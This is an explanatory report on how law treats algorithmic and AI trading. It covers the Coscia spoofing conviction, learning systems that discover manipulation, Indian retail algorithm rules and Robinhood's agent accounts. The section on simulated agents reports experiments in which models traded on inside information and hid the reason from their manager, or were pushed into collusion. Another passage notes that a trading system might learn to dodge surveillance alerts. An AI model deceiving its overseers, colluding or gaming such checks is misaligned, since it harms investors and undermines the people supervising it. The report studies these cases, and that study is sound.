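| Before the false orders | 5 | 20 |
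| With the false orders | 5 | 220 |
| After the trade | 0 | 15 |

Other traders, many of them using algorithms, now see 220 contracts for sale and bids for only five. This suggests that the price is about to fall, so one of the real sellers accepts $3.04 for five contracts rather than wait. The trader who placed the false orders then cancels them. A corn contract covers 5,000 bushels, so the trick saves that trader $250 at the seller's expense.

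Cancelling an order is not a crime in itself. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and a dealer has to withdraw a quote whenever the market moves. Guilt under American law therefore depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. Two traders could place and cancel identical orders, and only the one who had planned to cancel from the start would be guilty.

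### The evidence against Coscia

The Seventh Circuit's ruling on Coscia's appeal, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), is the fullest public account of the case. It describes about ten weeks of trading, starting in August 2011, that earned him $1.4 million. He placed small orders on one side of the market, some for only five contracts, and large orders on the other, often for fifty or more. One round of trading in copper futures took about two-thirds of a second, and his programs repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times.

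Coscia had commissioned the programs from Jeremiah Park, who testified at trial that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market, which Park took to mean provoking a reaction from other traders' algorithms. The programs cancelled the large orders when a very short time had passed, when the small order had traded, or when a large order began to trade. The last rule was especially damaging, because someone who really wants to sell fifty contracts does not usually cancel the order when a buyer appears.

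His trading records fitted Park's account:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share that traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share that traded on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | about 52% of his small orders |
| Share that stayed open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

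A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia used two order sizes and canceled them at very different rates. His average order was also about 16 times as large as his average trade, while the highest ratio among other traders was 2.64.

Coscia argued in his defence that his orders were real. Anyone could have traded against them, thousands of trades did result, and at times he risked up to $50 million. But he had no good explanation for why only the large orders avoided trading, and when the CFTC questioned him before the trial, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

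On 3 November 2015 the jury found Coscia guilty on all counts, according to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *High-Frequency Trader Sentenced to Three Years in Prison for Disrupting Futures Market* (2016) lists six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison and two years of supervised release. Reuters' *First U.S. trader convicted of spoofing sentenced to jail* (2016) reported that prosecutors had wanted a harsher sentence.

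The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in August 2017. Cleary Gottlieb (2017), another law firm, called the ruling the first guidance from a federal appeals court on the scope of the ban. Coscia had argued that the law was too vague to distinguish him from other traders who cancel orders. The court replied that legal orders may be canceled but are designed to trade under some conditions, whereas Coscia never meant his large orders to trade. It also accepted that prosecutors can prove intent indirectly, by combining many pieces of evidence that would not be enough individually.

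### When nobody gives the instruction

Suppose a firm builds a trading system that learns by trial and error. The firm tells it to maximise profit after costs and lets it place and cancel orders freely. During training, the system finds that its small orders do better when it also displays large ones and cancels them. Its trading records might look exactly like Coscia's, but much of the other evidence would be missing:

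| Evidence | In Coscia's case | With the learning system |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Make a decoy | Make a profit |
| Programmer's testimony | The design avoided trades in large orders | The design left the strategy open |
| Program | Written rules for cancelling | Learned parameters that may be unreadable |
| Trading records | Almost no large orders traded | Possibly the same |

The records would still show what the system did, but much less about what any person intended. Coscia's records counted against him because he had a program built to trade this way. An American company's intent normally comes from the people who act for it, so the company also has a strong defence if none of them planned the cancellations. The CFTC can bring civil cases, which require less proof than criminal ones, but the definition of spoofing still includes intent.

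This defence would weaken once someone noticed the pattern. If a manager sees that almost none of the system's large orders trade, understands why and leaves it running, a jury could treat that choice as intent. The same goes for a developer who deliberately trains a system on examples of spoofing. The hardest case is a firm that did not know, perhaps because it did not look carefully. Regulators could still penalise it for poor supervision, as the SEC did with Two Sigma, but that is a much less serious charge than spoofing.

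A learned strategy might also be less clear-cut than Coscia's. Suppose the system cancels 90% of its large orders but lets the rest trade when the price is good. A court would have to decide whether the large orders were decoys or genuine offers with strict conditions, which would be hard even if the trader were human.

Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, cite several laboratory studies in which trading agents discovered manipulation as their best strategy although nobody had intended it. They consider it unsettled how much human guidance, if any, agents would need to do this in a real market. They also expect authorities to find it increasingly hard to tell deliberate misconduct from careless development or oversight.

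### European rules that look at effects

The EU's 2014 Market Abuse Regulation relies less on intent. It counts an order as market manipulation if the order gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and it explicitly includes orders from algorithmic and high-frequency strategies (European Union, 2024). This part of the definition does not apply if the trader shows that the order had a legitimate reason and followed a practice the regulator has accepted.

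Under these rules, the learning system's large orders could count as manipulation even if nobody at the firm had planned them. Individuals are better protected because they are liable only if they took part in the decision, on terms set by national law. Criminal cases differ because a separate EU directive on criminal penalties requires countries to punish serious manipulation when it is intentional.

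Judging orders by their effects avoids much of the difficulty of proving a learning system's intent, but it can also catch honest traders. A dealer who offers 200 contracts and withdraws the offer two seconds later because of bad news has also shown the market supply that quickly disappeared. To tell this dealer from a spoofer, a regulator will probably ask why the order was withdrawn, which comes close to asking about intent. With a learning system, the regulator could at least look for a pattern, such as large orders that disappear whenever a small order on the other side has traded.

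In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Alessio Azzutti (2024) proposes that the EU go further by adopting several layers of liability and a definition of manipulation centred on harm. This would make it easier to penalise firms for what their systems do, but it could also make them liable for harm they could not realistically have foreseen.

### A defence for firms with good safeguards

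Insider dealing raises a similar problem. EU law forbids anyone who has inside information, such as news of a secret merger, from using it to trade. If they trade in the shares concerned, there is a strong presumption that they used it. A company can rebut this if it did not encourage the trade and had effective barriers that kept the information from the "natural person" who decided on the trade and from anyone who influenced that person. A natural person is a human being, so it is unclear how the defence applies when an AI system makes the decision.

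In *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, Poelzig and Dittrich propose extending this defence to autonomous AI. They would presume that the system's user knows any inside information the system processes. But a user with robust safeguards, such as strict control over the system's data and continuous monitoring, could rebut the presumption. The defence would also cover individuals who trade through AI. They reason that liability should not cover acts that a company cannot reasonably control.

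A bank might advise on a secret takeover while also running an autonomous trading system. If the system cannot reach the advisers' files and buys the target's shares based on public data, the extended defence gives a sensible result. The bank has done what the law would expect if a human trader had made the decision.

Suppose an adviser saves a memo about the takeover in the wrong folder, and the system reads it and buys the shares. If a human trader had read the memo, the existing defence would fail, because the barrier did not keep the information from the person who decided to trade. Under the proposal, the bank might escape liability if its safeguards were generally robust. The law would then be more lenient towards trading by machines than by people. This is hard to justify, because a bank can control which folders a program reads far more easily than what an employee overhears.

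The bank might also keep the profit. If it made €5 million from the trade and faced no penalty, it would have little financial reason to improve its filing. A narrower defence could spare the bank a fine but make it give up the €5 million. Current law already has one limit that would help in worse cases, since authorities can still find insider dealing if there was an illegitimate reason for the trade.

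Poelzig and Dittrich argue that a firm needs this defence because AI is so opaque that it is virtually impossible to show that a system did not use information it had. This may be too pessimistic. If the bank has kept the model and its inputs, it can test the system in a way nobody can test a human trader, by running the same decision 100 times with the memo and 100 times without it. If the system buys the shares 80 times with the memo and 78 times without it, the memo probably made little difference. If it buys them only 10 times without the memo, the bank has a serious problem.

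The defence covers only insider dealing, so even if courts accepted the extension, it would not help a firm whose system had learned to spoof.

### Insider trading by simulated agents

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how an AI trader would respond to inside information. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, played an investment manager at a fictional firm. It was under pressure to perform when it received a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager, although the prompt had not told it to lie. How often it made the trade depended heavily on whether its general instructions tolerated or discouraged such behaviour.

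GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still use the scenario. *When Agents Collude* (2026) measures how often an agent buys the shares after hearing the tip. Shkolnikov retested the reporting stage on two newer open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models had already received the tip and traded on it, and were then asked whether they had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured the probability they assigned to a false answer before they answered.

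When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The models were therefore sensitive to whether a lie could work. But the effect depended on how the questions were worded. With positive phrasing it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, and with negative phrasing it was 8 points in Gemma and 1 in Qwen.

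Another test bears more directly on proving a person's intent. Some prompts gave the model a reason to hide the tip, since the firm would reverse the trade if a report named a non-public source. Others also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A prompt containing such an instruction would be strong evidence against whoever wrote it, much as Coscia's request for a decoy was, while one that only sets a profit target would prove little.

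Shkolnikov argues that none of these experiments shows that a model has a deceptive aim of its own, because the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. This objection matters more for AI safety than for financial law, where the question is which person or company is responsible. The experiments are also weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way at a real firm. The researchers chose the tip, the pressure and the question, and the agents faced no broker's checks or compliance department. A model may also behave differently if it treats the situation as fiction.

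Someone outside the firm can also try to draw an agent into misconduct. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) used chat transcripts from a lawsuit over silver prices to build a simulation in which Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model, traded silver for a bank. A trader at another bank repeatedly asked it for help moving the price. The experiments included 260 simulations in total, and the main experiment varied how the other trader worded the requests.

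With neutral wording, the agent traded in the requested direction after 3 of 60 requests, or 5%. This rose to 25% when the other trader warned of losses, and to 33% when the message also made the agent responsible for preventing them. Mentioning gains had no clear effect. Pressure from the agent's own management made it trade 10 to 19 times as much but did not make it collude more often.

Margolin cautions that these scores do not show an intent to collude, since an agent might have traded in the same direction for its own reasons. But the market data were the same under every wording, so the wording very probably caused most of the difference. In a real case of this kind, the messages would give investigators good evidence of the other trader's intent, but the agent's owner might have known nothing about the scheme.

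### Collusion without communication

Trading algorithms might also cooperate without exchanging messages, and a simple example shows why this could be profitable. Two firms know that a share priced at $50 is really worth $53. Each share they buy raises the price by one cent, and both pay the final price.

| Shares bought by firm A and firm B | Final price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
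| 100 and 100 | $52.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| 75 and 75 | $51.50 | $112.50 | $112.50 |
| 100 and 75 | $51.75 | $125.00 | $93.75 |

Both firms do better if both hold back, but each can gain by buying more while the other holds back. In ordinary competition they end up buying 100 each. If they agreed to buy only 75, they would be colluding.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether algorithms could reach such an outcome without an agreement. It simulated a market in which a few traders repeatedly buy and sell assets whose value they know. Other participants include noise traders who trade at random, investors who ignore new information about an asset's value, and a market maker who sets the price.

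Each informed trader is a separate algorithm that uses Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error). The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable each order size is in each situation, based on the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value. After every trade, it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

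Here α determines how quickly the algorithm replaces old experience with new, and ρ is the weight it gives to future profits. Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.95, the old estimate and the best next estimate are both $10, and the trade earns $4. The new information is worth $4 + 0.95 × $10 = $13.50, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from $10 to $13.50, to $10.35. The algorithm usually picks the order size with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often as training continues.

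The algorithms learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have in ordinary competition. This happened in two ways, depending on the market. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored new information, prices were a fairly good sign of whether the others had traded cautiously. The algorithms then did so until the price moved too far, after which they traded aggressively for a period. This works like a punishment, even though no algorithm has information that competitors exist.

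In noisier markets, the cause was a flaw in how the algorithms learned. Suppose aggressive trading earns $100 on average and cautious trading $90. After bad luck, an algorithm's estimate for aggressive trading might fall to $60. It then switches to cautious trading and rarely tries aggressive trading again, so it does not discover its mistake. If good luck raises the estimate to $140, the algorithm keeps trading aggressively and the estimate soon falls back towards $100. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and all the algorithms drift towards caution. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

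In both cases, trading without moving the price became harder, and prices reflected the assets' true values less accurately. Dou and colleagues say competition law largely fails to cover such behaviour because it depends on evidence of communication or shared intent. European rules on manipulation might not cover it either, since buying fewer shares than a competitor would is not obviously a false signal.

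Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", especially for algorithms that hold back because of a learning error. But worse prices hurt investors just as much when nobody agreed to harm them. The more important question is whether the result would hold outside the simulation.

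Dou and colleagues show that collusion without communication is possible, but not that it is happening or how much it would cost investors. Their simulated market follows the same rules forever, and its informed traders know exactly what each asset is worth. In a real market, conditions change, new competitors arrive, and a firm that notices its algorithm is trading too cautiously can replace it. Azzutti and colleagues warn against generalising from simplified markets to real ones, where learning agents have far more to track, though they expect more capable methods to remove some of these obstacles.

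### Records, surveillance and human review

A firm that wants to use a learning system cannot be sure what the system will discover or how a court would treat it. Careful record-keeping is one of the cheapest ways to prepare. A firm that keeps its instructions, training objectives, model versions and input data can show that nobody asked for decoy orders, and can rerun a disputed decision. Rerunning it may be impossible if the model belongs to an outside supplier that has since withdrawn it. The same records would help convict a firm that did ask for decoy orders.

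A firm's own surveillance can find a spoofing pattern before a regulator does. The firm could compare how often its large and small orders trade and raise an alert when the small ones trade ten times as often. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, Coscia's small orders traded about 445 times as often as his large ones. His programs placed roughly 9,000 large orders a day on average, so this alert could have appeared on the first day. But if the firm penalises a learning system for every alert, the system may learn to avoid alerts rather than stop spoofing, for example by varying the sizes of its orders.

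A person then has to review the alerts. Coscia's orders, like Knight's, were too fast for anyone to approve one by one. A reviewer can instead examine a new strategy before the firm uses it, and decide whether to switch it off after an alert. This review creates a legal risk, because a firm that has seen the pattern can no longer say it did not know. Some American firms might be tempted not to look, but they would risk penalties for poor supervision, and in the EU ignorance would be a much weaker defence.

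Prosecutors expected this kind of caution when they sought a prison sentence for Coscia, which they argued would lead hedge funds and trading firms to review their trades closely. Such reviews can do less about collusion. A firm can test its algorithm against copies of itself to see whether they learn to hold back, but it cannot see its competitors' algorithms. Only an exchange or a regulator can compare the orders of several firms, and even they would struggle to tell collusion from ordinary caution.

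## India's registration of retail trading algorithms

In India, a stock exchange must approve a trading algorithm before a broker can offer it to private investors, and must also approve later changes. European rules instead leave firms to test and authorise their own algorithms. The Indian requirement comes from *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, a circular that the country's markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), sent to exchanges and brokers in February 2025.

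Indian institutions could already trade by algorithm, under guidelines from 2012. Private investors did so with much less supervision, by connecting a program to their broker's API (application programming interface), which let the program send orders. Business Standard's *Sebi extends timeline to roll out algo trading rules for retail investors* (2025) cites a SEBI study that helps explain the appeal. In the year to March 2024, algorithms produced 97% of foreign investors' profits in futures and options, and 96% of the profits of firms trading their own money. Both groups have better data, faster connections and more staff than private investors, so a private investor's algorithm would not necessarily make money.

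### From the circular to full enforcement

SEBI originally wanted the rules to apply from 1 August 2025, but it left much of the detail to the exchanges and a forum of brokers. The National Stock Exchange (NSE) issued its detailed procedures only on 22 July. SEBI then moved the start to 1 October, and on 30 September it gave brokers that were not ready a further series of deadlines.

Under this timetable, set out in SEBI (2025), brokers with working systems started on 1 October. The others had to apply to register at least one strategy by 31 October, finish registering their products and a few strategies by 30 November, and join a mock trading session by 3 January 2026. Those that missed a deadline could not take on new private clients for this kind of trading from 5 January. The whole framework has applied to every broker since 1 April 2026.

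It was still in force in November 2026, when NSE updated its page for companies that want to supply algorithms. The page refers them to admission criteria from April 2026. Some details could change, because in June SEBI (2026) opened a consultation on exchanges' rules for trading software and technology. SEBI plans to follow this with a master circular, which brings an area's rules together in one document.

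### How an algorithm reaches the exchange

An investor who has written a trading program first needs an API key from a broker. The broker must link the key to a static IP address, or fixed internet address, to identify where orders come from. Finsec Law Advisors' *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the investor may change this address only once a week and that all sessions must end each day.

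The investor does not have to register a program that sends no more than 10 orders a second to an exchange. A faster program must be registered through the broker. If it isn't, the broker must reject the orders above that threshold. The investor may share a registered program only with a spouse, dependent children and dependent parents.

The registration threshold of ten orders a second is generous for a private investor. One reader of Zerodha's *A comprehensive overview of NSE’s circular on the new retail algo trading* (2025), a large broker's guide to the rules, reported placing about 12 orders a day. But the threshold limits only speed, so a program could send 225,000 orders without registration over NSE's trading day of six and a quarter hours. Zerodha's own limit was much lower, at 3,000 orders a day for most customers.

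Companies that supply algorithms to investors, which SEBI calls algo providers, face stricter rules. They must join the exchange's panel of vetted suppliers and register every algorithm, even slow ones. Brokers must also register the algorithms they offer themselves. According to NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), providers' algorithms must run on the broker's servers, while investors who write their own algorithms run them on their own machines.

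Each order carries a code for its route. NSE treats every order from a customer's API as algorithmic, and its *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025) gives these orders a code beginning with twelve fours. Each order also carries an algorithm identifier. A registered algorithm has its own identifier, which a provider's customers can use at several brokers, while unregistered algorithms share a generic one. NSE fines brokers ₹10,000 (about $110) a day for algorithmic orders without a valid identifier.

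The broker must monitor the orders in real time and check them against its risk limits. The broker is legally the principal and the provider is its agent, so the broker is responsible for orders from an algorithm it did not write. It is also solely responsible for handling customers' complaints about algorithmic trading.

The exchange can use a kill switch to block all orders with a particular identifier. SEBI calls this the last level of defence against a malfunction and expects it to work automatically under conditions set in advance. If a provider's algorithm fails at five brokers, the exchange can stop it at all of them without waiting for each broker to act. The kill switch is less useful against a faulty unregistered program, because unregistered programs share a generic identifier and blocking it would also stop other investors' programs. The exchange would probably have to ask the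 broker, which can find the customer through the API key.

### Disclosed and hidden logic

SEBI classifies an algorithm as white-box if the user can see and reproduce its logic, and as black-box if the user can do neither. The classification does not depend on complexity, so even a two-line rule is a black box if its provider keeps it secret.

A provider of black-box algorithms must register with SEBI as a research analyst, a status meant for people and firms that publish investment research. It must also keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If an algorithm's logic changes, the provider must register it as a new algorithm and write a new report.

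| Algorithm | Registration | When the logic changes |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's own, up to 10 orders a second | None | No approval needed |
| Investor's own, above 10 orders a second | With the exchange, through the broker | The exchange must approve the change |
| Provider's white box | With the exchange, at any speed | The exchange must approve the change |
| Provider's black box | With the exchange, at any speed, by a registered research analyst | New registration and new research report |

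Research analyst status gives SEBI direct authority over companies that it otherwise leaves exchanges and brokers to supervise. The report may achieve less, because the provider only has to confirm to the exchange that it exists, and nobody outside the company might read it until something goes wrong.

### A fixed rule and an agent that rewrites itself

A simple trading program might compare a share's average closing price over the last 5 days with its average over the last 20. It buys 10 shares when the 5-day average rises above the 20-day average and sells them when the 5-day average falls below it. If the 20-day average is ₹500 and the 5-day average rises from ₹499 to ₹502, the program buys the next morning. Anyone who applied the same rule to the same prices would get the same order.

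An investor who writes this program needs an API key and a static IP address but no registration, because the program sends at most one order a day. NSE does not allow algorithms to use market orders, which trade at any available price, so the program must set a limit price. A provider that sells the program and discloses the rule needs one approval, and another if it later changes the 20-day average to a 30-day one.

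An AI agent could read the day's news and results each evening, rewrite its strategy and trade on the new version the next morning. If a provider sells this agent to the public, most of the steps are no harder than for the fixed rule, since the API key, the identifier and the kill switch work the same way. Running on the broker's servers may be awkward if the agent depends on a language model hosted elsewhere, but a broker could arrange a connection.

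The hard step is getting changes approved. If the agent rewrites its algorithm every trading day, the provider would need about 250 approvals a year. If customers cannot see the logic, each change would also need a new registration and a new research report. The agent could draft the reports, but it cannot approve its own registration. SEBI lets exchanges set their own processing times, with a faster track for certain types such as execution algorithms. If an exchange took ten working days, the agent would have written about ten newer versions before each one started trading, which would make it of little use for responding to the previous day's news.

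The provider could submit a new version once a month, which would cut submissions to 12 a year but give up most of the speed of nightly updates. Disclosing each night's strategy as readable code might make the strategy a white box and remove the need for research reports, but the exchange would still have to approve each change.

A more promising approach is to seek approval for a range of behaviour, much as a European firm might test a range. SEBI requires approval for "any modification or change", but it also tells exchanges to specify when an algorithm needs a new approval. An exchange might therefore let the moving-average program choose any length from 15 to 30 days for its longer average. An agent could then tune its strategy but not invent a new one.

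An investor who builds the same agent for personal use, however, does not need to register it as long as it stays within 10 orders a second, and can let it rewrite itself every night. India's rules therefore make self-changing systems very hard to sell but barely restrict slow ones built for personal use.

It is unclear which investors have this freedom. According to Tiwari in *Street signs*, NSE has told brokers and providers that static IP access is only for investors who use programming knowledge to develop their own algorithms. Someone who describes a strategy in plain English and has a language model write the code may not qualify. Above the threshold, an investor's agent would fit SEBI's definition of a black box if the investor cannot follow its logic. However, the duty to become a research analyst falls on providers, and an investor with one private agent is not obviously a provider.

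Exchanges separately collect some information on AI. IndiaLaw LLP's *NSE Circular On AI/ML Reporting* (2026) describes brokers' duty to report their AI and machine-learning systems, every six months if they use algorithmic software. The form asks for each system's name, type and date of first use. An agent that rewrites itself nightly would change about 125 times between reports, so the form can help an exchange find such systems but not follow what they do.

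### Protection for investors

The main argument for the rules is that they let an exchange trace a bad trade to its source. If thousands of customers at several brokers use one provider's algorithm, a shared identifier lets the exchange see that one program caused all their orders, which might otherwise look unrelated. The identifier would also help investigate algorithms that collude or manipulate prices without being instructed to, because investigators could follow one algorithm's orders over months. They would learn less from the generic identifier.

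The rules are also a response to mis-selling. *Algo-Trading*, an online index of Indian circulars and orders, lists SEBI penalties against several brokers over their links with TradeTron, a platform for automated strategies, in cases involving assured returns. No trading strategy can guarantee a profit, but investors who cannot see a strategy's logic cannot easily question such a promise. The new system makes the broker responsible for the provider, which gives the broker a reason to refuse providers that promise returns.

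Customers may mistake an exchange's approval for a recommendation. SEBI requires exchanges to test algorithms and monitor their behaviour, but not to judge whether a strategy is likely to make money, so an approved and fully traceable algorithm can still lose its users' savings.

Clear rules can also make a service cheaper. When NSE published its standards in May 2025, Zerodha cut the monthly price of its market data API from ₹2,000 to ₹500 because offering it now carried less legal risk.

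### Costs, uptake and ways around registration

For many investors, the most immediate burden was the need for a static IP address. Some of Zerodha's customers complained that their internet providers did not offer one or sold it only to businesses. They could rent a server with a static address instead, though one reader thought this excessive for a small investor. Zerodha also expected to pass the exchange's registration charges on to customers.

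Investors who had to register worried about revealing their strategies, as American futures firms did when the CFTC asked for their source code. Zerodha replied that institutions already go through this process and that NSE must keep the details confidential. SEBI has told exchanges to adopt safeguards such as encrypted submissions and non-disclosure agreements, which reduce the risk of a leak but do not remove it.

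Brokers had to rebuild their systems, which is partly why full enforcement began eight months after the original start date. Mint's *Why are brokerages struggling to implement algo trading for retail investors?* reports that hosting algorithms took time because clients want different strategies and settings. The cost of rebuilding may favour large brokers and their own products. By March 2026, according to Mint's *Sebi’s algo rules spark race among brokers to build in-house strategies*, Kotak Securities was preparing an in-house algorithm and Motilal Oswal planned to expand its offer. Investors may trust a broker more than an unknown provider, but a broker that earns fees from trading has a reason to promote strategies that trade often.

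NSE's *Algo Provider* (2025) provisionally admitted Neutrino Trading in November 2025. By the end of July 2026, when NSE admitted Futures Unchained, at least eleven providers had joined the panel. Nine of these eleven offered only white-box algorithms, whose strategies are disclosed. NSE admitted Stratzy Fintech for black-box algorithms alone and Modern Algos for both kinds. The extra duties may well have discouraged black-box providers, but the notices do not show how many companies applied or how many investors use the approved algorithms.

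Critics can also point to trading that avoids registration. Tiwari reports that NSE has warned brokers and providers not to misuse static IP access by classing ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" clients. An investor in that class can run a slow algorithm without the exchange's approval, so a provider could use the label to sell a strategy that the exchange has never seen. The warning suggests that NSE considered this a real problem, but it doesn't show how common the misuse was.

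Brokers must now obtain an undertaking from each such client, who confirms that they qualify and gives up the right to use the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker may have to pay ₹5,000 for each missing undertaking, up to a total of ₹100,000 (about $1,100). The penalty reaches this maximum at 20 clients, so a broker missing 1,000 undertakings would pay only ₹100 for each. An ordinary investor who signs without understanding the form could end up with an unapproved algorithm and less protection than a customer who used the registered route.

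## Brokerage accounts for AI agents in 2026

American brokers can let private investors trade through AI agents without an exchange's prior approval, which Indian brokers need before offering an algorithm. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood, which has about 29 million customers, announced a separate account in which a customer's own agent could choose and place trades (Robinhood, 2026). Four months later, it unveiled agents that run inside its app. Customers decide how much freedom their agent has and, under Robinhood's terms, pay for its mistakes.

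### How an agent connects and trades

Robinhood customers can connect an AI agent they already use, such as Claude or ChatGPT, by giving it the web address of Robinhood's trading service. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents work with outside apps and services. The customer then logs in, opens an agentic account and moves money into it, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

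The agent trades by calling tools, which are commands that Robinhood's systems carry out. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for finding a company's ticker symbol, getting its share price, checking whether Robinhood allows trading in it, and placing or cancelling an order. If a customer types "buy $200 of shares in that carmaker", the agent can find the symbol, get a price and place the order without further help.

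Another tool simulates an order and returns any warnings. An agent might skip it, because orders are placed through a separate tool. Running the simulation may not help much if the agent has misinterpreted the customer's request, since the same agent interprets the warnings.

At first, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they had bought. The comparison site Finder reports that they can now also trade options and cryptocurrency, but not futures or event contracts (bets on outcomes such as elections). Options make mistakes more expensive because they can expire worthless within days, while a share rarely loses all its value that quickly.

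The separate account protects the customer's other money because the agent cannot trade with it. It protects privacy much less, because a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of every Robinhood account the customer has. Once this information reaches the AI company, that company's terms apply to it and Robinhood's security no longer protects it.

Robinhood notifies the customer whenever the agent trades, and its app shows a live record of the agent's activity, profits and losses. The customer can disconnect the agent with one tap, but this may not cancel open orders, as a firm's kill function does. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, warned that pausing the agent would not cancel orders Robinhood had already received. If the same is true for customers, someone who disconnects a faulty agent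 still has to cancel its open orders separately.

### Approvals and continuous trading

At launch, Robinhood did not guarantee that a person would see each order. It said agents would preview orders "when appropriate", and customers could tell an agent to trade without asking. The in-app agents came with a stricter setting called trade approvals, which lets the customer review each trade before the agent places it. Robinhood (2026) said in September that the setting would be on by default and that customers could change it at any time. Its product page still showed the setting as on by default at the end of October. According to Finder, Robinhood was still introducing approvals for outside agents, and not every customer had them.

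A preview is weaker than an approval because it relies on the agent. In a long conversation, an agent might lose track of an instruction to ask first, or wrongly conclude that the customer has already agreed. If Robinhood's own systems hold every order until the customer approves it, neither mistake can lead to an unapproved trade.

Many customers will probably leave the default approvals on, at least at first. But approvals are a nuisance for anyone whose strategy trades often, and they defeat the purpose of a strategy that trades overnight. Customers who keep them on may stop reading the requests, as Citigroup's trader did with the warnings.

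Robinhood has also announced Loops, standing instructions that an agent repeats on a schedule or around the clock. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, quotes the company's example of an overnight strategy that looks for opportunities while the customer sleeps. At the end of October, Robinhood still listed Loops as coming soon.

The version that employees tested had a similar feature, called automations. These could run as often as once a minute and place one or more trades each time. That allows at least 390 trades in a normal six-and-a-half-hour American trading session. With approvals off, an automation could keep trading until the employee paused or deleted it.

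The delay to Loops doesn't prevent continuous trading altogether. For example, Robinhood suggests instructing outside agents to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day, which requires checking the price repeatedly. The customer's own AI software can do this through the existing connection if it can run on a schedule. Loops would mainly offer the same thing to people who don't want to set up such software.

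### How many customers have agents

The number of these accounts has grown quickly from zero. The Information reported more than 70,000 by early July, and Robinhood put the number at over 150,000 customers at the end of September. Finder gives a later count of about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion traded. That count is still only about 0.7% of Robinhood's customers.

The sums are also small. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on the company's 27 October earnings call that customers hold over $250 million in agentic accounts, according to a Chinese report of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Robinhood's customers have almost $400 billion with the company in total, so agents control about 0.06% of it. If 200,000 customers hold the agentic accounts, the average is $1,250 each, though the money is surely spread unevenly, with many nearly empty accounts and a few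 large ones.

Robinhood announced that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform that often, but most of the tools only look things up. The total comes to about 200 tool calls a day for each of 150,000 customers. An agent could easily make that many without placing an order, by checking the prices of a few shares every few minutes.

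The figures therefore show real interest in agentic trading, but most customers seem to be trying it with money they can afford to lose. The figures do not show how many customers have turned off approvals, which would be a better measure of how much autonomy people want.

### What other companies offer

Robinhood's rivals differ mainly in whether customers bring their own agent or use the company's. Roberts reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the trading platform eToro let customers connect their own agents through MCP. Roberts says the same of the broker Public, but Finder describes Public as keeping AI inside its own app. Both could be right if Public offers the two options, as Robinhood does.

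The Market Access Rule covers only securities, so it does not apply when an agent buys bitcoin, whether at Coinbase or through Robinhood's cryptocurrency business. The customer then depends more on the limits the company chooses to provide.

Webull lets outside agents trade more kinds of products than Robinhood does. According to Finder, its customers' agents can already trade futures and event contracts. Such competition will probably push brokers to offer agents more products and interrupt them less, unless a costly accident or a regulator makes brokers more careful.

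### Disclaimers and the duties of a broker

Robinhood's disclaimers put nearly all the responsibility on the customer, who must monitor the account, make sure the agent is working as intended, and "assume all risk" for its orders. Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents.

A contract can settle some questions about who pays for a loss, but it cannot release a broker from securities law. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any agreement to waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules under it or FINRA's rules. Several duties therefore continue whatever the customer has accepted:

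| Duty | How it applies to an agent's order |
|---|---|
| Market access | The broker that sends the order to an exchange must check it first, whoever or whatever chose it |
| Best execution | The broker must seek the best terms reasonably available for the customer |
| Supervision | The broker must watch its customers' orders for signs of manipulation |
| Best interest | The broker must act in a private investor's best interest when it recommends a trade |

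The first three apply to orders, whether an agent or a person places them. Robinhood may decline to supervise the agents, but it must still supervise their trading. If Robinhood passes an order to a wholesale dealer that sends it on to an exchange, the dealer may be responsible for the market access checks instead.

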